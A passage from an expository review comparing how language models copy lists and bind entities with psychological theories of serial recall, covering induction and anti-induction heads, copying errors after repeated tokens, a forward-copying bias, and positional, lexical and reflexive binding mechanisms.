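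CMR also fits well to a head that isn't an induction head, one whose attention peaks at lag 0, on the earlier copy of the same word. The curves show attention scores before softmax, and softmax exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose a head's scores are 10 at lag +1, 7 at +2 and 6 at −1. They fall off on both sides, as the human curve does. Softmax turns them into weights of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the head copies almost nothing but the word at lag +1. A model can therefore have human-like attention scores and still produce output that is nothing like human recall.

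Later work found further limits to the resemblance. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* trained small GPT-2-style models and tracked their attention during training. In the heads that favoured lag +1, attention declined gradually over the words after the matching one but not over the words before it. The decline was also short, with a time constant of mostly two to four tokens, whereas people show the effect over a wide range of time scales. In the models' output, the probability of the successor rose about tenfold after some 1,000 training steps. Removing the roughly 5% of heads with an induction score above 0.01 eliminated the preference for the successor, while removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had much less effect.

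In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested four transformers and three models that carry the past forward in a running state of fixed size. When a word was repeated, all seven models favoured the word that had followed it before (the peak at +1), even though two of them, Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, have no attention. The peak alone therefore doesn't prove that a model has an induction circuit, and it is weak evidence that the model's memory resembles human memory. Several kinds of network may simply learn to continue repeated text in the same way.

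The strength of the preference also depended on where the word had occurred in the prompt. Mistral favoured words that followed late occurrences, and Falcon-Mamba favoured words that followed early ones. In a simple chain, a link's strength would not depend on its position, although links could fade or compete for attention.

In their second experiment, Bajaj and colleagues placed five three-word episodes in a long random text. All five had the same middle word, so that word alone could not identify the right third word. When the prompt ended with the first two words of one episode, the four transformers mostly gave the highest probability to that episode's third word, with smaller peaks for the third words of the other episodes. At least two words must have contributed to the cue, as in compound chaining.

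Removing high-scoring heads often weakened this distinction between episodes. In the experiment with a single repeated word, removing them lowered the successor's probability more than removing random heads did in 13 of 16 comparisons, but the median difference was only 0.0035 percentage points. The finding agrees with the two earlier ablation studies, but it is not an independent replication because largely the same group at Indiana University ran all three.

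### The missing errors

Psychologists learned most about serial order from people's mistakes, but language models make very few when repeating a random list. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave digit lists to nine models and 50 people. The people recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model perfectly recalled lists of up to twenty. Telling the models to act as human participants did not change their scores on this task. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports nearly perfect recall, though its models made human-like errors when they had to recognise words instead.

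No published serial-recall experiment seems to give language models confusable letters or count their transpositions, and none of the studies above tested for protrusions or fill-in. Models with 50 heads removed make many errors, but these would reflect the damage as well as how the model normally recalls a list.

The error most like a transposition comes from the 2-back task, a recognition task in which a model reads a series of letters and judges whether each matches the letter two places earlier. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tested 15 models and included lures, which match the letter one or three places earlier. The models wrongly accepted a median of 79% of the lures, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters. Neighbouring places seem easy to confuse here, as positional theories predict. But a model might make this error by attending to the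 wrong letter or by attending to the right one and misreading it, and the false acceptances alone do not show which. The task also does not show what a model does when it only has to repeat a list.

Models also produce intrusions from earlier material. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) analysed 9,753 errors by 54 models in a condition where older information interferes with newer. In 56.1% of those errors, the model gave an earlier value from the correct category, which resembles a person producing an item from a previous list. However, the classification does not test whether the item kept its place in the list, as a protrusion must.

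### How a head finds the previous token

The induction circuit needs positional information to make its links, so it is not pure chaining. In the list K R B T, the previous-token head at B has to find R, the token one place back, but the letters themselves don't indicate which token that is. Ji-An and colleagues describe the simplest solution, in which the query holds the current token's position, the keys hold the positions of earlier tokens, and the query matches the key whose position is one lower.

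The training experiments in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* give some support for this dependence. Each multiplied a small model's position vectors by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. As the multiplier rose from 0.5 to 2, the average induction score rose from 0.0006 to 0.0055, although the number of induction heads fell from 25 to 13. Without position vectors, six induction heads still appeared, with an average score of 0.0010. The models predicted text about equally well in every case.

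The way GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, finds the previous token makes it less surprising that some induction heads survive. Averaging its position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens share the same one, hardly changes its output or the attention of its main previous-token heads. The exact information comes from some heads in the first layers that spread their attention fairly evenly over everything before the current token. Since no token can attend to later ones, the output of these heads depends on how far along the text the token is, which gives the next layers a second and more useful record of position.

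Several early previous-token heads use this record indirectly. They give higher scores to tokens further along the text and a lower score to any token that matches the current one. The heads can't attend to later tokens, and the current token gets a lower score because it matches itself, so the previous token scores highest. The method is imprecise, and it fails when the same token occurs twice in a row. A head in the fifth layer combines the results of the early heads and puts about a hundred times as much attention on the previous token as on everything else.

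Altering this head shows that its records serve as links. In one prompt, GPT-2 small predicts "turtle" after "ninja" with 99% probability, because "turtle" has already followed "ninja" in the text. Redirecting the head so that "pirate" carries the record of "ninja", and doubling the head's output, raises the probability of "pirate" to 65% and lowers that of "turtle" to 26%. Without the doubling, the prediction changes little, probably because the early heads still supply the true record.

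The model uses position here only as an offset of one token, and the cue for B is still the letter R. A person hearing the list can tell that R and B are neighbours from timing, because R is still fresh in memory when B arrives. A transformer can process the whole list in parallel, so it has to work out which tokens are neighbours from their positions. Using position to form a link is therefore much weaker evidence against chaining than using it to retrieve an item would be.

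The second version of the circuit, which Ji-An and colleagues matched to CMR, uses position in retrieval. Elhage and colleagues note that it requires positional information in the residual stream. All four families in the 500-word test use RoPE, which does not put any there. But the early heads in GPT-2 small create positional information from the order in which tokens can read one another, and heads in a RoPE model could do the same. Both versions predict the peak at +1 and its loss under ablation, so we cannot tell from these experiments which one a large model uses.

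## Copying text with repeated words, and copying backwards

A model that copies by linking each word to the next should have trouble when a word occurs twice with different words after it, or when the model has to copy text backwards. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested both cases on two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two of Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion), all from 2024, each with and without instruction tuning.

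In the retrieval tasks, the prompt gives a string of characters and then a cue, and the model has to write the character just to the right or left of the cue in the string. If the cue occurs more than once, the task specifies whether to use the first or last occurrence. In the copying tasks, the model has to write out the whole string, forwards or backwards.

| Task | String | Right or forward | Left or backward |
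|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, cue occurs once | K R B T, cue R | B | K |
| Retrieve, first occurrence | K R B R T, cue R | B | K |
| Retrieve, last occurrence | K R B R T, cue R | T | B |
| Copy, no repeats | K R B T | K R B T | T B R K |
| Copy, with repeats | K R B R T | K R B R T | T R B R K |

### Nonsense Latin

The models copied strings of up to 50 characters forwards almost perfectly, even when characters repeated. Veitsman and colleagues needed longer text to get errors, so they generated 1,500 paragraphs of about 500 tokens in the style of lorem ipsum, the mock Latin used as filler. Starting from one paragraph, they shuffled the words within sentences, doubled some words and repeated some sentences up to four times. The models could not use meaning to predict the next word, and the exact text is unlikely to appear in any training data. With the same prompts, the models had perfectly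 copied passages of similar length from recent research papers, so they could follow the instruction.

The researchers called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it at different points in the paragraph. They aligned each copy with its original to find the last correct token before each stretch of errors. In every model they tested, that token was almost always ambiguous.

In one example, the original ended with "dolorem tempora magnam" and a full stop. The model copied those words but continued with "velit neque", because "velit" had followed "magnam" earlier in the paragraph. It then wrote "Non etincidunt dolorem tempora magnam" a second time before stopping.

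A simple chain would make this mistake, because "magnam" is the cue for every word that has followed it. Once the model has written "velit", that word cues the words after the wrong "magnam", so the model continues from there. A positional code does not use the current word as its cue, so there is no obvious reason for its errors to cluster after ambiguous tokens.

The result is a little less striking than the paper suggests, because ambiguous tokens probably fill more than half of the 500 places. A typical paragraph had about 32 distinct ambiguous tokens and 40 distinct unambiguous ones, but an ambiguous token must occur at least twice, while an unambiguous one may occur only once. Still, if errors started at random, a fair number should have started at unambiguous tokens, and hardly any did. The analysis also left out copies whose length was far from the original's, so it may have missed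 the worst runaway errors.

### Why short strings cause so little trouble

The models copied the short strings almost perfectly, which suggests that the last character was not their only cue. If it were, many of these strings should have caused errors as well, because characters often repeat within them. For example, a string of 50 characters drawn uniformly at random from the 62 letters and digits has, on average, about 20 pairs of places that hold the same character, usually followed by different characters.

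The models may have matched several characters at once. In the same string, the average number of repeats is 0.3 for sequences of two characters and 0.005 for sequences of three, so the last three characters would nearly always be enough to find the right place. In the nonsense Latin, whole sentences repeat, so a model might have to match a dozen words or more to tell two places apart.

This explanation is an inference, because Veitsman and colleagues did not test how many characters their models matched, but evidence from another model supports it. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined the attention heads of a 7-billion-parameter model as it read ordinary prose. Some heads strongly favoured the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Nearly all of these heads favoured it more when the tokens before the two occurrences also matched,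 and the preference grew with the length of the match. The study did not ablate any of these heads, so it does not show how much the model's output depends on them.

The explanation also predicts that copying gets worse as a string becomes more repetitive, even at the same length. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested this with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 tokens until the string was 1,000 tokens long, then flipped individual tokens at random. The more blocks survived intact, the less accurately all three models copied the string. Flipped tokens help a model that finds its place by matching content, because they distinguish otherwise identical parts of the string, but a model that looked up the next position wouldn't need them.

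Matching several tokens is still chaining, of the compound kind. It moves the point of failure from repeated words to repeated passages.

### The forward advantage

Every model in Veitsman and colleagues' experiments was better at retrieving to the right than to the left, and better at copying forwards than backwards. Larger and instruction-tuned models did better on the backward tasks but did not close the gap. The gap appeared at every length and with every style of prompt, including prompts that contained only worked examples, so it cannot come from how the models interpret words like "right" and "backward". The right and left versions of each retrieval task used the same strings, so neither direction had easier material.

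Retrieval with a repeated cue was poor in both directions, and the results varied a lot with the prompt. Copying therefore gives clearer evidence of a forward advantage, because the prompt's wording hardly affected the results there.

The bias could matter in practice, for example in programming. Programmers use a system called Git to record changes to their code, and its log lists these changes, or commits, from newest to oldest. Undoing a series of commits requires that order, but applying them to another version of the program requires the oldest first. Veitsman and colleagues generated logs of 10 to 25 commits and asked for the commits in one order or the other. The Llama models reproduced the original order almost perfectly but were less accurate when they had to reverse it.

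The Qwen models scored 10% or less even with five commits, so the researchers excluded them, and the practical result comes from only one family of models. Reversing a log is also more complicated than reversing a string, because the model has to copy each line forwards and then jump back to the start of the previous line. This might be difficult for reasons unrelated to weak backward links. In practice, a model could avoid the problem by writing a short program, as the instruction-tuned models tended to do until the researchers prompted them not to.

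### The circuit for going backwards

A transformer can move backwards through a list with the same records that it uses to move forwards. In K R B T, for example, a previous-token head has left a record of K at R. Suppose the cue R now appears and the model has to write the letter before it. The circuit that Veitsman and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. At the new R, a later head forms a query that represents R.
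2. The query matches the earlier R, because the head compares it with the letters themselves.
3. The head copies the record stored at the earlier R, which is K.

This later head is an anti-induction head. An induction head instead matches the record and copies the letter. To reverse the whole list, the model writes T, finds the earlier T, copies its record to get B, and continues this way to K.

Each record therefore works as a link in both directions, so a reversal takes one step per letter and needs no separate backward links. Repeated letters again make the cue ambiguous. In K R B R T, the cue R matches both earlier Rs, whose records are K and B.

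Veitsman and colleagues tested the two circuits by having models copy short strings of different letters forwards or backwards. They first ran the model while blocking each letter in the original string from reading the letter before it, and saved the keys and values. In a second run, they inserted the saved keys where an induction head would look for a match, or the saved values where an anti-induction head would copy a record. The rest of the model ran normally.

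Disabling the induction heads in this way ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying, and disabling the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. In models fine-tuned on one of the tasks, disabling the heads relevant to that task reduced accuracy to zero, while disabling the other heads did not change it.

This is better evidence than the ablations with the 500-word lists, where removing random heads sometimes did as much damage as removing the targeted ones. Each circuit is a control for the other, since a general disruption would have harmed copying in both directions. But the strings had no repeated letters, so the experiment does not show how a model copies strings with repeats.

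Before fine-tuning, the induction heads were also stronger than the anti-induction heads, measured by how much they attended to the relevant letter. Training on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads. Veitsman and colleagues conclude that the difference in strength explains the forward advantage. This is plausible, but they did not directly adjust the heads' strength to see whether the gap would close.

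### Which tasks extend to longer strings

A transformer that learns a task from short strings may fail on longer ones. To predict which tasks transformers would still solve on longer strings, Veitsman and colleagues used a theory by Huang and colleagues based on a very simple programming language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program can check which token is at a given place, look back a fixed number of tokens, count the earlier places that meet some condition, and compare the counts. Huang and colleagues proved that if a single C-RASP program solves a task at every length, a transformer that learns the task from short examples will also solve longer ones, assuming an idealised form of training. For tasks with no such program, the evidence that transformers fail on longer strings comes from experiments.

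A simple program can retrieve the neighbour of a unique cue by checking which pairs of neighbours have occurred. In K R B T, the pairs are KR, RB and BT. Given the cue R, the pair that starts with R supplies the letter on the right, and the pair that ends with R supplies the letter on the left. Both directions need the same pairs, so neither should be harder to extend. The program can copy a string without repeats by applying this step again and again. Veitsman and colleagues prove that direction makes no difference for any of their tasks.

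Repetition matters because the same letter can be followed by different letters. In K R B R T, R is followed by both B and T. A program can still find the first R, because it can check at each letter whether that letter has appeared before. It cannot find the last R, because its counts ignore the order of distant positions and it can look back only a fixed number of tokens. Copying with repeats is impossible for a different reason. The program has to store all its information about the first half of a string in a fixed number of counts, and these hold only slightly more information as the string grows. An exact copy needs all the information in the string, which is more than the counts can hold once the string is long enough.

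Veitsman and colleagues tested these predictions by fine-tuning GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on each task separately. Training inputs had up to 100 characters and test inputs had 101 to 200, counting both the original and the copy in the copying tasks. The model stayed perfect on the longer inputs in all six tasks that have a C-RASP program: retrieval with a unique cue, retrieval from the first occurrence, and copying without repeats, each in both directions. Accuracy fell in the other four tasks, retrieval from the last occurrence and copying with repeats, again in both directions. The researchers counted only runs in which the model had mastered its training examples, so the drop does not come from a failure to learn the task at all. Fine-tuning also largely removed the gap between directions.

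Before fine-tuning, Llama and Qwen had shown almost the opposite pattern on short strings. They were nearly perfect at copying with repeats, even though the theory predicts that this skill should not extend to longer strings. They were poor at retrieving from the first occurrence, which the theory predicts should extend. The theory covers what a transformer can learn to do on strings longer than those it trained on, and it does not reliably predict what a model already does well at familiar lengths.

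### Training and architecture

The direction bias most likely comes from training. The theory gives no reason for it, and small transformers that Veitsman and colleagues trained from scratch matched the theory's predictions in both directions. Predicting ordinary text probably requires continuing a repeated phrase more often than reversing it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) offers indirect evidence that induction heads form in response to what training requires. It gave 1.7-billion-parameter models a built-in component for copying earlier text, and the rest of the network developed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

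However, Veitsman and colleagues did not analyse any training data, so the cause of the bias remains a guess. They also fine-tuned only GPT-2, which encodes position differently from Llama and Qwen. Nobody has shown that the same fine-tuning would remove the bias from the larger models in which they measured it.

The trouble with repeated items comes from how the architecture supplies position. Guo and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with RoPE on strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of them repetitive. Near that maximum length, the models exactly copied 97% of random strings, 81% of moderately repetitive ones, and 26% of strings made of a single repeated letter, though this last figure varied widely between training runs. Their own smaller model, which tracks position by rotating the values, copied all three kinds perfectly. When they applied the same rotations to the queries and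 keys instead, the model copied no 2,000-letter string exactly.

An ordinary transformer's architecture allows it to copy by position. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy every string made from two symbols, up to a length that depends on how large its weights can be. But learning to do so is difficult. RoPE makes it easy to look back a fixed distance, whereas to write the tenth token of a copy, the model must look back to the tenth token of the original, and that distance changes with the length of the string.

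Wen and colleagues examined a small RoPE model trained to copy and found signs of both methods. Some attention in the first layer went to the markers around the original string, which would help the model work out positions, and some followed the pattern of an induction head. The head in the last layer attended to the correct token but also to wrong ones nearby, at regular intervals. They conjecture that large models use a similar mixture, because those models copy less accurately as the text gets longer or more repetitive, but they examined attention only in small models.

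They then changed the positional encoding to give each token a line number and a column number. If the original and the copy are on separate lines, matching tokens are always the same number of columns apart. The researchers pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models with each encoding and fine-tuned them to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. On a highly repetitive kind of string that was not in the fine-tuning data, the RoPE model copied 22% correctly at 1,000 tokens and none at 8,000. The model with line and column numbers copied 100% correctly at 1,000 tokens and 87% at 8,000.

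It is less certain that the errors in the nonsense Latin have the same cause. The theory predicts failures on inputs longer than those in training, but Llama and Qwen were trained on texts much longer than 500 tokens. Veitsman and colleagues say they do not know which lengths count as familiar for these models. The formal proof also does not cover RoPE, which both families use. In small RoPE models trained from scratch, even copying without repeats did not extend perfectly to longer strings, although the theory predicts that it should. The researchers got it to extend only by training models to retrieve a single neighbour and then applying them one step at a time.

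## Finding who goes with what in a long list

Copying a list only requires finding the next item, but many questions about a text require finding the item that goes with another one. For example, a model given "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" and asked what Joe loves should answer "jam". Researchers call this problem binding. A model could store a link from Joe to jam, or it could work out that Joe is in the second clause and retrieve the item in that clause. Experiments on texts with two or three pairs suggested that models use position, but experiments with longer lists showed that position explains only part of what they do.

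### Labels for pairs

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that a model attaches the same label, called a binding identifier, to both members of a pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the item with Bob's label.

Their main test used a Llama model with 30 billion parameters and texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They first altered the positional encoding used by attention, gradually swapping the positions of the two names, or of the two countries. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not relying on token positions to match each person with a country.

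Feng and Steinhardt then treated the label as a vector that the model adds to its representation of the word:

$\Gamma(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)$

Here $f(a)$ represents the word a, and $b(k)$ is the label of pair k. Names and countries each have their own $f$ and $b$. Averaging over many texts removes the differences between words and leaves the difference between two labels. Using this difference to exchange the labels of the two countries reduced accuracy from at least 99% to 3% or less, because the model now gave Alice's answer for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Exchanging the labels of the names had the same effect, and exchanging both sets of labels brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

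*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) identifies a small set of directions in the activations that mainly encodes the order of the pairs and determines which items the model binds together. Each label therefore seems to be the pair's number in the list rather than an arbitrary tag. This ordinal position doesn't depend on the token index, which would explain why moving the tokens made so little difference.

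### Looking back for the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model might use these numbers. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. They propose the following steps:

1. The model gives every character, container and drink an ordering identifier, which marks it as the first or second of its kind.
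2. It copies the identifiers of the character and the container to the drink's token, where they serve as an address.
3. When the question names a character and a container, the model copies the same identifiers to the last token of the prompt, where they serve as a pointer.
4. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the drink's own ordering identifier.
5. Attention then uses that identifier to find the drink's token and bring back the word.

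Prakash and colleagues call each of these matches a lookback. If they are right, there should be a stage at which the last token holds the number of the answer but not yet the answer. They looked for this stage by patching Llama 3 70B. Suppose the drinks in the original story are beer and then coffee, and the answer is "coffee". In another story, the answer is the first drink, "tea". The researchers copied the last token's activation from the tea story into the original one. After layer 56, the patch made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activation already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it made the model answer "beer". Beer is wrong in both stories, but it is the first drink in the original, so it is the answer they would expect if the activation held only the number.

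This is good evidence for a positional code, because an induction head searches with a word, whereas the model here must have used something like "first". But a story with two characters has no middle, so the experiment could not show whether the position numbers still work in a longer list.

### Three routes to the same answer

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) extended the lists to 20 clauses and compared three ways of finding the answer. Suppose the fourth clause is "Tim loves tea" and the question is what Tim loves. The positional mechanism stores the number four and reads out the item in the fourth clause. The lexical mechanism stores the name Tim and retrieves the item that goes with it. The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to tea and follows it to the token for tea.

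The reflexive mechanism makes more sense for the question "Who loves tea?" than for a question whose answer is tea, where it may seem redundant because a model with a pointer to tea has more or less found the answer. A token receives no information from later tokens, so the token for Tim has no record of tea for the question to match. But the token for tea can hold a pointer to Tim. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model collects this pointer from the earlier "tea", passes it to the last token and follows it to Tim. The circuit for copying backwards also uses a record stored at the later word, but that record supplies the word itself instead of a pointer to it.

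In ordinary use, all three mechanisms give the same answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired each text with another that has the same words in different combinations.

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
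| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on the second text and copied the last token's activation into the run on the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. This activation could contain the number two, the name Ann or a pointer to pie. In the original text, the number two would lead to the second clause and the answer "jam", the name Ann would lead to "ale", and the pointer would lead to "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer is still "tea". The model's answer therefore shows which kind of information it used.

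Blocking attention between particular tokens gave further support. The lexical mechanism needs only the word in the question, while the reflexive mechanism must retrieve a pointer from the earlier clause. When the answer came first in its clause, blocking attention from the question's word to its earlier occurrence cut accuracy to 6%. When the lexical mechanism could supply the answer, accuracy was still 90% with attention blocked from that word to all the listed items.

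### Twenty clauses

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote ten tasks, each using a different kind of text, such as a list of which object is in which box or the entries in a Python dictionary. They tested all nine models on two of the tasks, and two of the models on all ten.

The pattern was much the same throughout. When the patch pointed to the first or last of 20 clauses, position almost entirely determined the answer. When the patch pointed to the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. Some of the remaining answers came from the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Others matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the clause that position pointed to, so the model often had the position roughly right.

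When clauses had three items, the balance also depended on which item was the answer. The model relied mostly on the reflexive mechanism if the answer came first in its clause, mostly on the lexical mechanism if it came last, and on both if it came in the middle. This is what one would expect from one-way attention.

Position became a less reliable guide in the middle of the list as the list grew from 3 clauses to 20. Because longer lists also make longer texts, the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler to match the length of the 20-clause list. The results still depended mainly on the number of clauses. The model seems to have more trouble telling many positions apart than reaching far back in the text.

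Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found a likely reason. Zhou measured how the activation at the end of the prompt changes when the question switches from one fact to another, and averaged the change over many texts. Adding the average change for "first to second" to a new text, with new names and foods, should move the answer to that text's second fact. In lists of four facts, this steering produced the intended answer 84% of the time in Qwen, 54% in Gemma and 36% in Llama. Adding random directions of the same length almost never did.

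The vectors represent the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When the question was about someone in Carol's place, the activation was closer to the one for the second fact in at least 96% of cases in all three models. In lists of up to eight facts, the activations for later facts lay closer together, and steering towards a fact worked less well when its activation was close to those of other facts. Feng and Steinhardt had already found a similar problem with two pairs, where accuracy fell to about 50% if the two labels were too similar.

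### Pointer or answer

The paired texts above are a weak point in the evidence for the reflexive mechanism. If the model answers "pie" after the patch, the activation may have contained either a pointer to pie or the answer itself.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that its answer was a word missing from the original, such as "cod". An activation that already holds the answer should make the model write "cod", but a pointer should not, because the original text has no "cod" to point to. When they patched Gemma 2 2B at the usual layer, the model did not write "cod".

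When the researchers patched one layer later, where the model has already retrieved the answer, it wrote "cod", so it does not simply avoid answers that are missing from the text. The activation at the earlier layer must therefore have held something that works only if the word is present, as a pointer does. Without a usable pointer, the model relied on position instead and often chose a clause near the right one.

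### A bell curve and two spikes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the mixture in a formula. Each clause i receives a score:

$Y_i = w_{pos}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{lex}\,[i = i_L] + w_{ref}\,[i = i_R]$

The positional term is a bell curve of width $\sigma$ centred on $i_P$, the clause that position points to. Each square bracket equals 1 for one clause and 0 for the rest, so the lexical mechanism adds $w_{lex}$ only to clause $i_L$, and the reflexive mechanism adds $w_{ref}$ only to clause $i_R$. The width $\sigma$ depends on where $i_P$ is in the list, just as $w_{lex}$ depends on where $i_L$ is and $w_{ref}$ on where $i_R$ is. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

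In the example with Ann and Tim, the positional term points to clause 2, the lexical term (the name Ann) to clause 1 and the reflexive term (the pointer) to clause 3. In the next table, these terms have illustrative weights of 5, 1.5 and 0.5, and only the width of the bell curve changes.

| Answer | Score, wide curve (σ = 1) | Probability | Score, narrow curve (σ = 0.4) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
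| ale (lexical) | 1.21 + 1.5 = 2.71 | 51% | 0.22 + 1.5 = 1.72 | 4% |
| jam (positional) | 1.99 | 25% | 4.99 | 94% |
| pie (reflexive) | 1.21 + 0.5 = 1.71 | 19% | 0.22 + 0.5 = 0.72 | 1% |
| tea (original answer) | 0.27 | 4% | 0.00 | 1% |

Position determines the answer when its curve is narrow, but a wide curve spreads its influence over neighbouring clauses, so the lexical term determines the answer even though the lexical term's weight is unchanged. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms can therefore dominate in the middle of a list without being any stronger there. Without patching, all three terms point to the same clause, and a spike on the right answer compensates for a wide positional curve.

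The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B's answers in lists of 20 clauses. They patched the model 150 times for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ and averaged the probabilities. They then scored the formula on combinations they had not used for fitting. A score of 1 means the predicted and actual probabilities are identical, and 0 means they do not overlap. The scores below are averages over questions about the first, middle and last item of a clause.

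| Terms in the formula | Similarity to the model's answers |
|---|---|
| Blurred position, lexical and reflexive | 0.95 |
| Sharp position, lexical and reflexive | 0.85 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| None (every clause equally likely) | 0.50 |
| Sharp position only | 0.44 |

The 0.44 that Gur-Arieh and colleagues present as the score of the prevailing view is for a version that puts all the probability on one clause, and it is lower than the score for treating every clause as equally likely. When the probability can spread to nearby clauses, position alone scores 0.76, which is higher than either of the other mechanisms alone. The results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that models always identify the exact clause number, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they rely mainly on position.

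The formula also leaves out interactions that the researchers observed between the mechanisms, because it only adds the terms. The lexical mechanism had more influence when it pointed to a clause near the one that position pointed to, and less when it pointed near the reflexive mechanism's clause. The formula still fits very well, perhaps partly because it only has to predict averages over 150 runs, which is easier than predicting individual answers.

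### Filler between the clauses

Real documents rarely state facts in an unbroken list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler such as "this is a known fact" between the clauses, up to 500 tokens at a time, and retested Gemma 2 2B. The mixture stayed much the same even when the text was ten times as long.

With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence. Position and the unexplained answers around it gained a little, but position also became less precise. The model had almost no usable positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first clause, but retained more about the second half.

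The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents. That is plausible, but the padding test covered only the number of a clause, in one small model and one kind of text. Padding could affect a learned code for time in a long text differently.

### Models with different mixtures

The nine models all use RoPE in every layer. Some newer designs vary the positional encoding from layer to layer, for example by leaving it out of the layers that can read the whole text. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models with lists of 20 items and compared the shares of answers that matched the positional, lexical and reflexive predictions. Position had the largest share in all 13 models with RoPE throughout, while an item-based mechanism had the largest share in all of the other nine, which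 vary the encoding. Position's share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model. However, its lowest share in the first group is close to its highest in the second, and the groups differ in much besides the encoding.

A comparison of three small models, trained with the same settings, gives better evidence about the cause. The first used RoPE and full attention in every layer, and its ratio of positional to item-based answers was 0.30. The second kept RoPE in every layer but limited attention in half of them to nearby tokens, which raised the ratio to 0.40. The third also removed RoPE from the layers that attend to the whole text, which lowered the ratio to 0.14. A simple classifier could read an item's position in the list from the activations with 95% accuracy in the first model but only 83% in the third. It could identify the item's partner with about 99% accuracy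 in both.

The model with less positional information was much better at finding several values stored under one key in a long text (81% against 35%), but worse at picking one key from four when the keys shared two of their four words (57% against 85%). Item-based retrieval has trouble when items look alike, and their positions in the list could help tell them apart.

A single attention head can also use both kinds of information. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) examines heads in Llama 3.1 8B that find which of nine boxes holds an object. In these heads, two or three dimensions of the queries and keys encoded the order of the object-box pairs, and nine or ten encoded the identity of the object. Swapping the order information of two boxes moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one. Swapping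 the identity information also moved some of it, and swapping both moved most of it.

### Blurred positions and human transpositions

Positional theories explain human transpositions by activation spreading to neighbouring places, and the bell curve resembles that spread. The models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched made similar choices, picking an answer less often the farther it was from the clause that position pointed to. The ends of the list were also the most reliable, as they usually are when people recall a list.

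These answers come from runs in which a patch put the mechanisms in conflict. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) examines the mistakes that models make without a patch. In all seven models tested, an item's place in the list helped to predict whether the model would get it wrong. But the wrong answer was a neighbour of the right one no more often than chance, so position can influence when a model fails without producing human-like transpositions. Errors were also rarest at the start of the list and did not become rarer again at the end, though the 256 tokens of filler before each question may have caused that.

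Protrusions are a closer parallel. Positional theories explain them by assuming that all lists share the same cue for each position. The patching and steering experiments show that models have such cues, because the cue for "second" taken from one text picks out the second fact in another. In theories of human recall, parallel chains can imitate a shared cue, but they are a less likely explanation here because the language models answer a single question without reciting the list up to that point. However, the researchers moved the cue between texts themselves and did not test whether models make protrusions without this intervention.

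The lexical mechanism links items within a clause, such as Ann to ale. Chaining also needs links between clauses, such as from ale to Joe, which the lexical mechanism does not provide. A model could have perfect links within every clause and still not represent which clause came next. Lexical answers are therefore evidence against a purely positional account of binding, but they do not show that the model stores the order of the clauses as a chain.

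The reflexive pointer fits neither the chaining account nor the positional one. It points directly to the answer, without using the answer's place in the list or the item before it. Psychologists' theories of serial recall include nothing obviously like it, perhaps because the pointer solves a problem that comes from one-way attention.

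## Judging which passage of a novel came first

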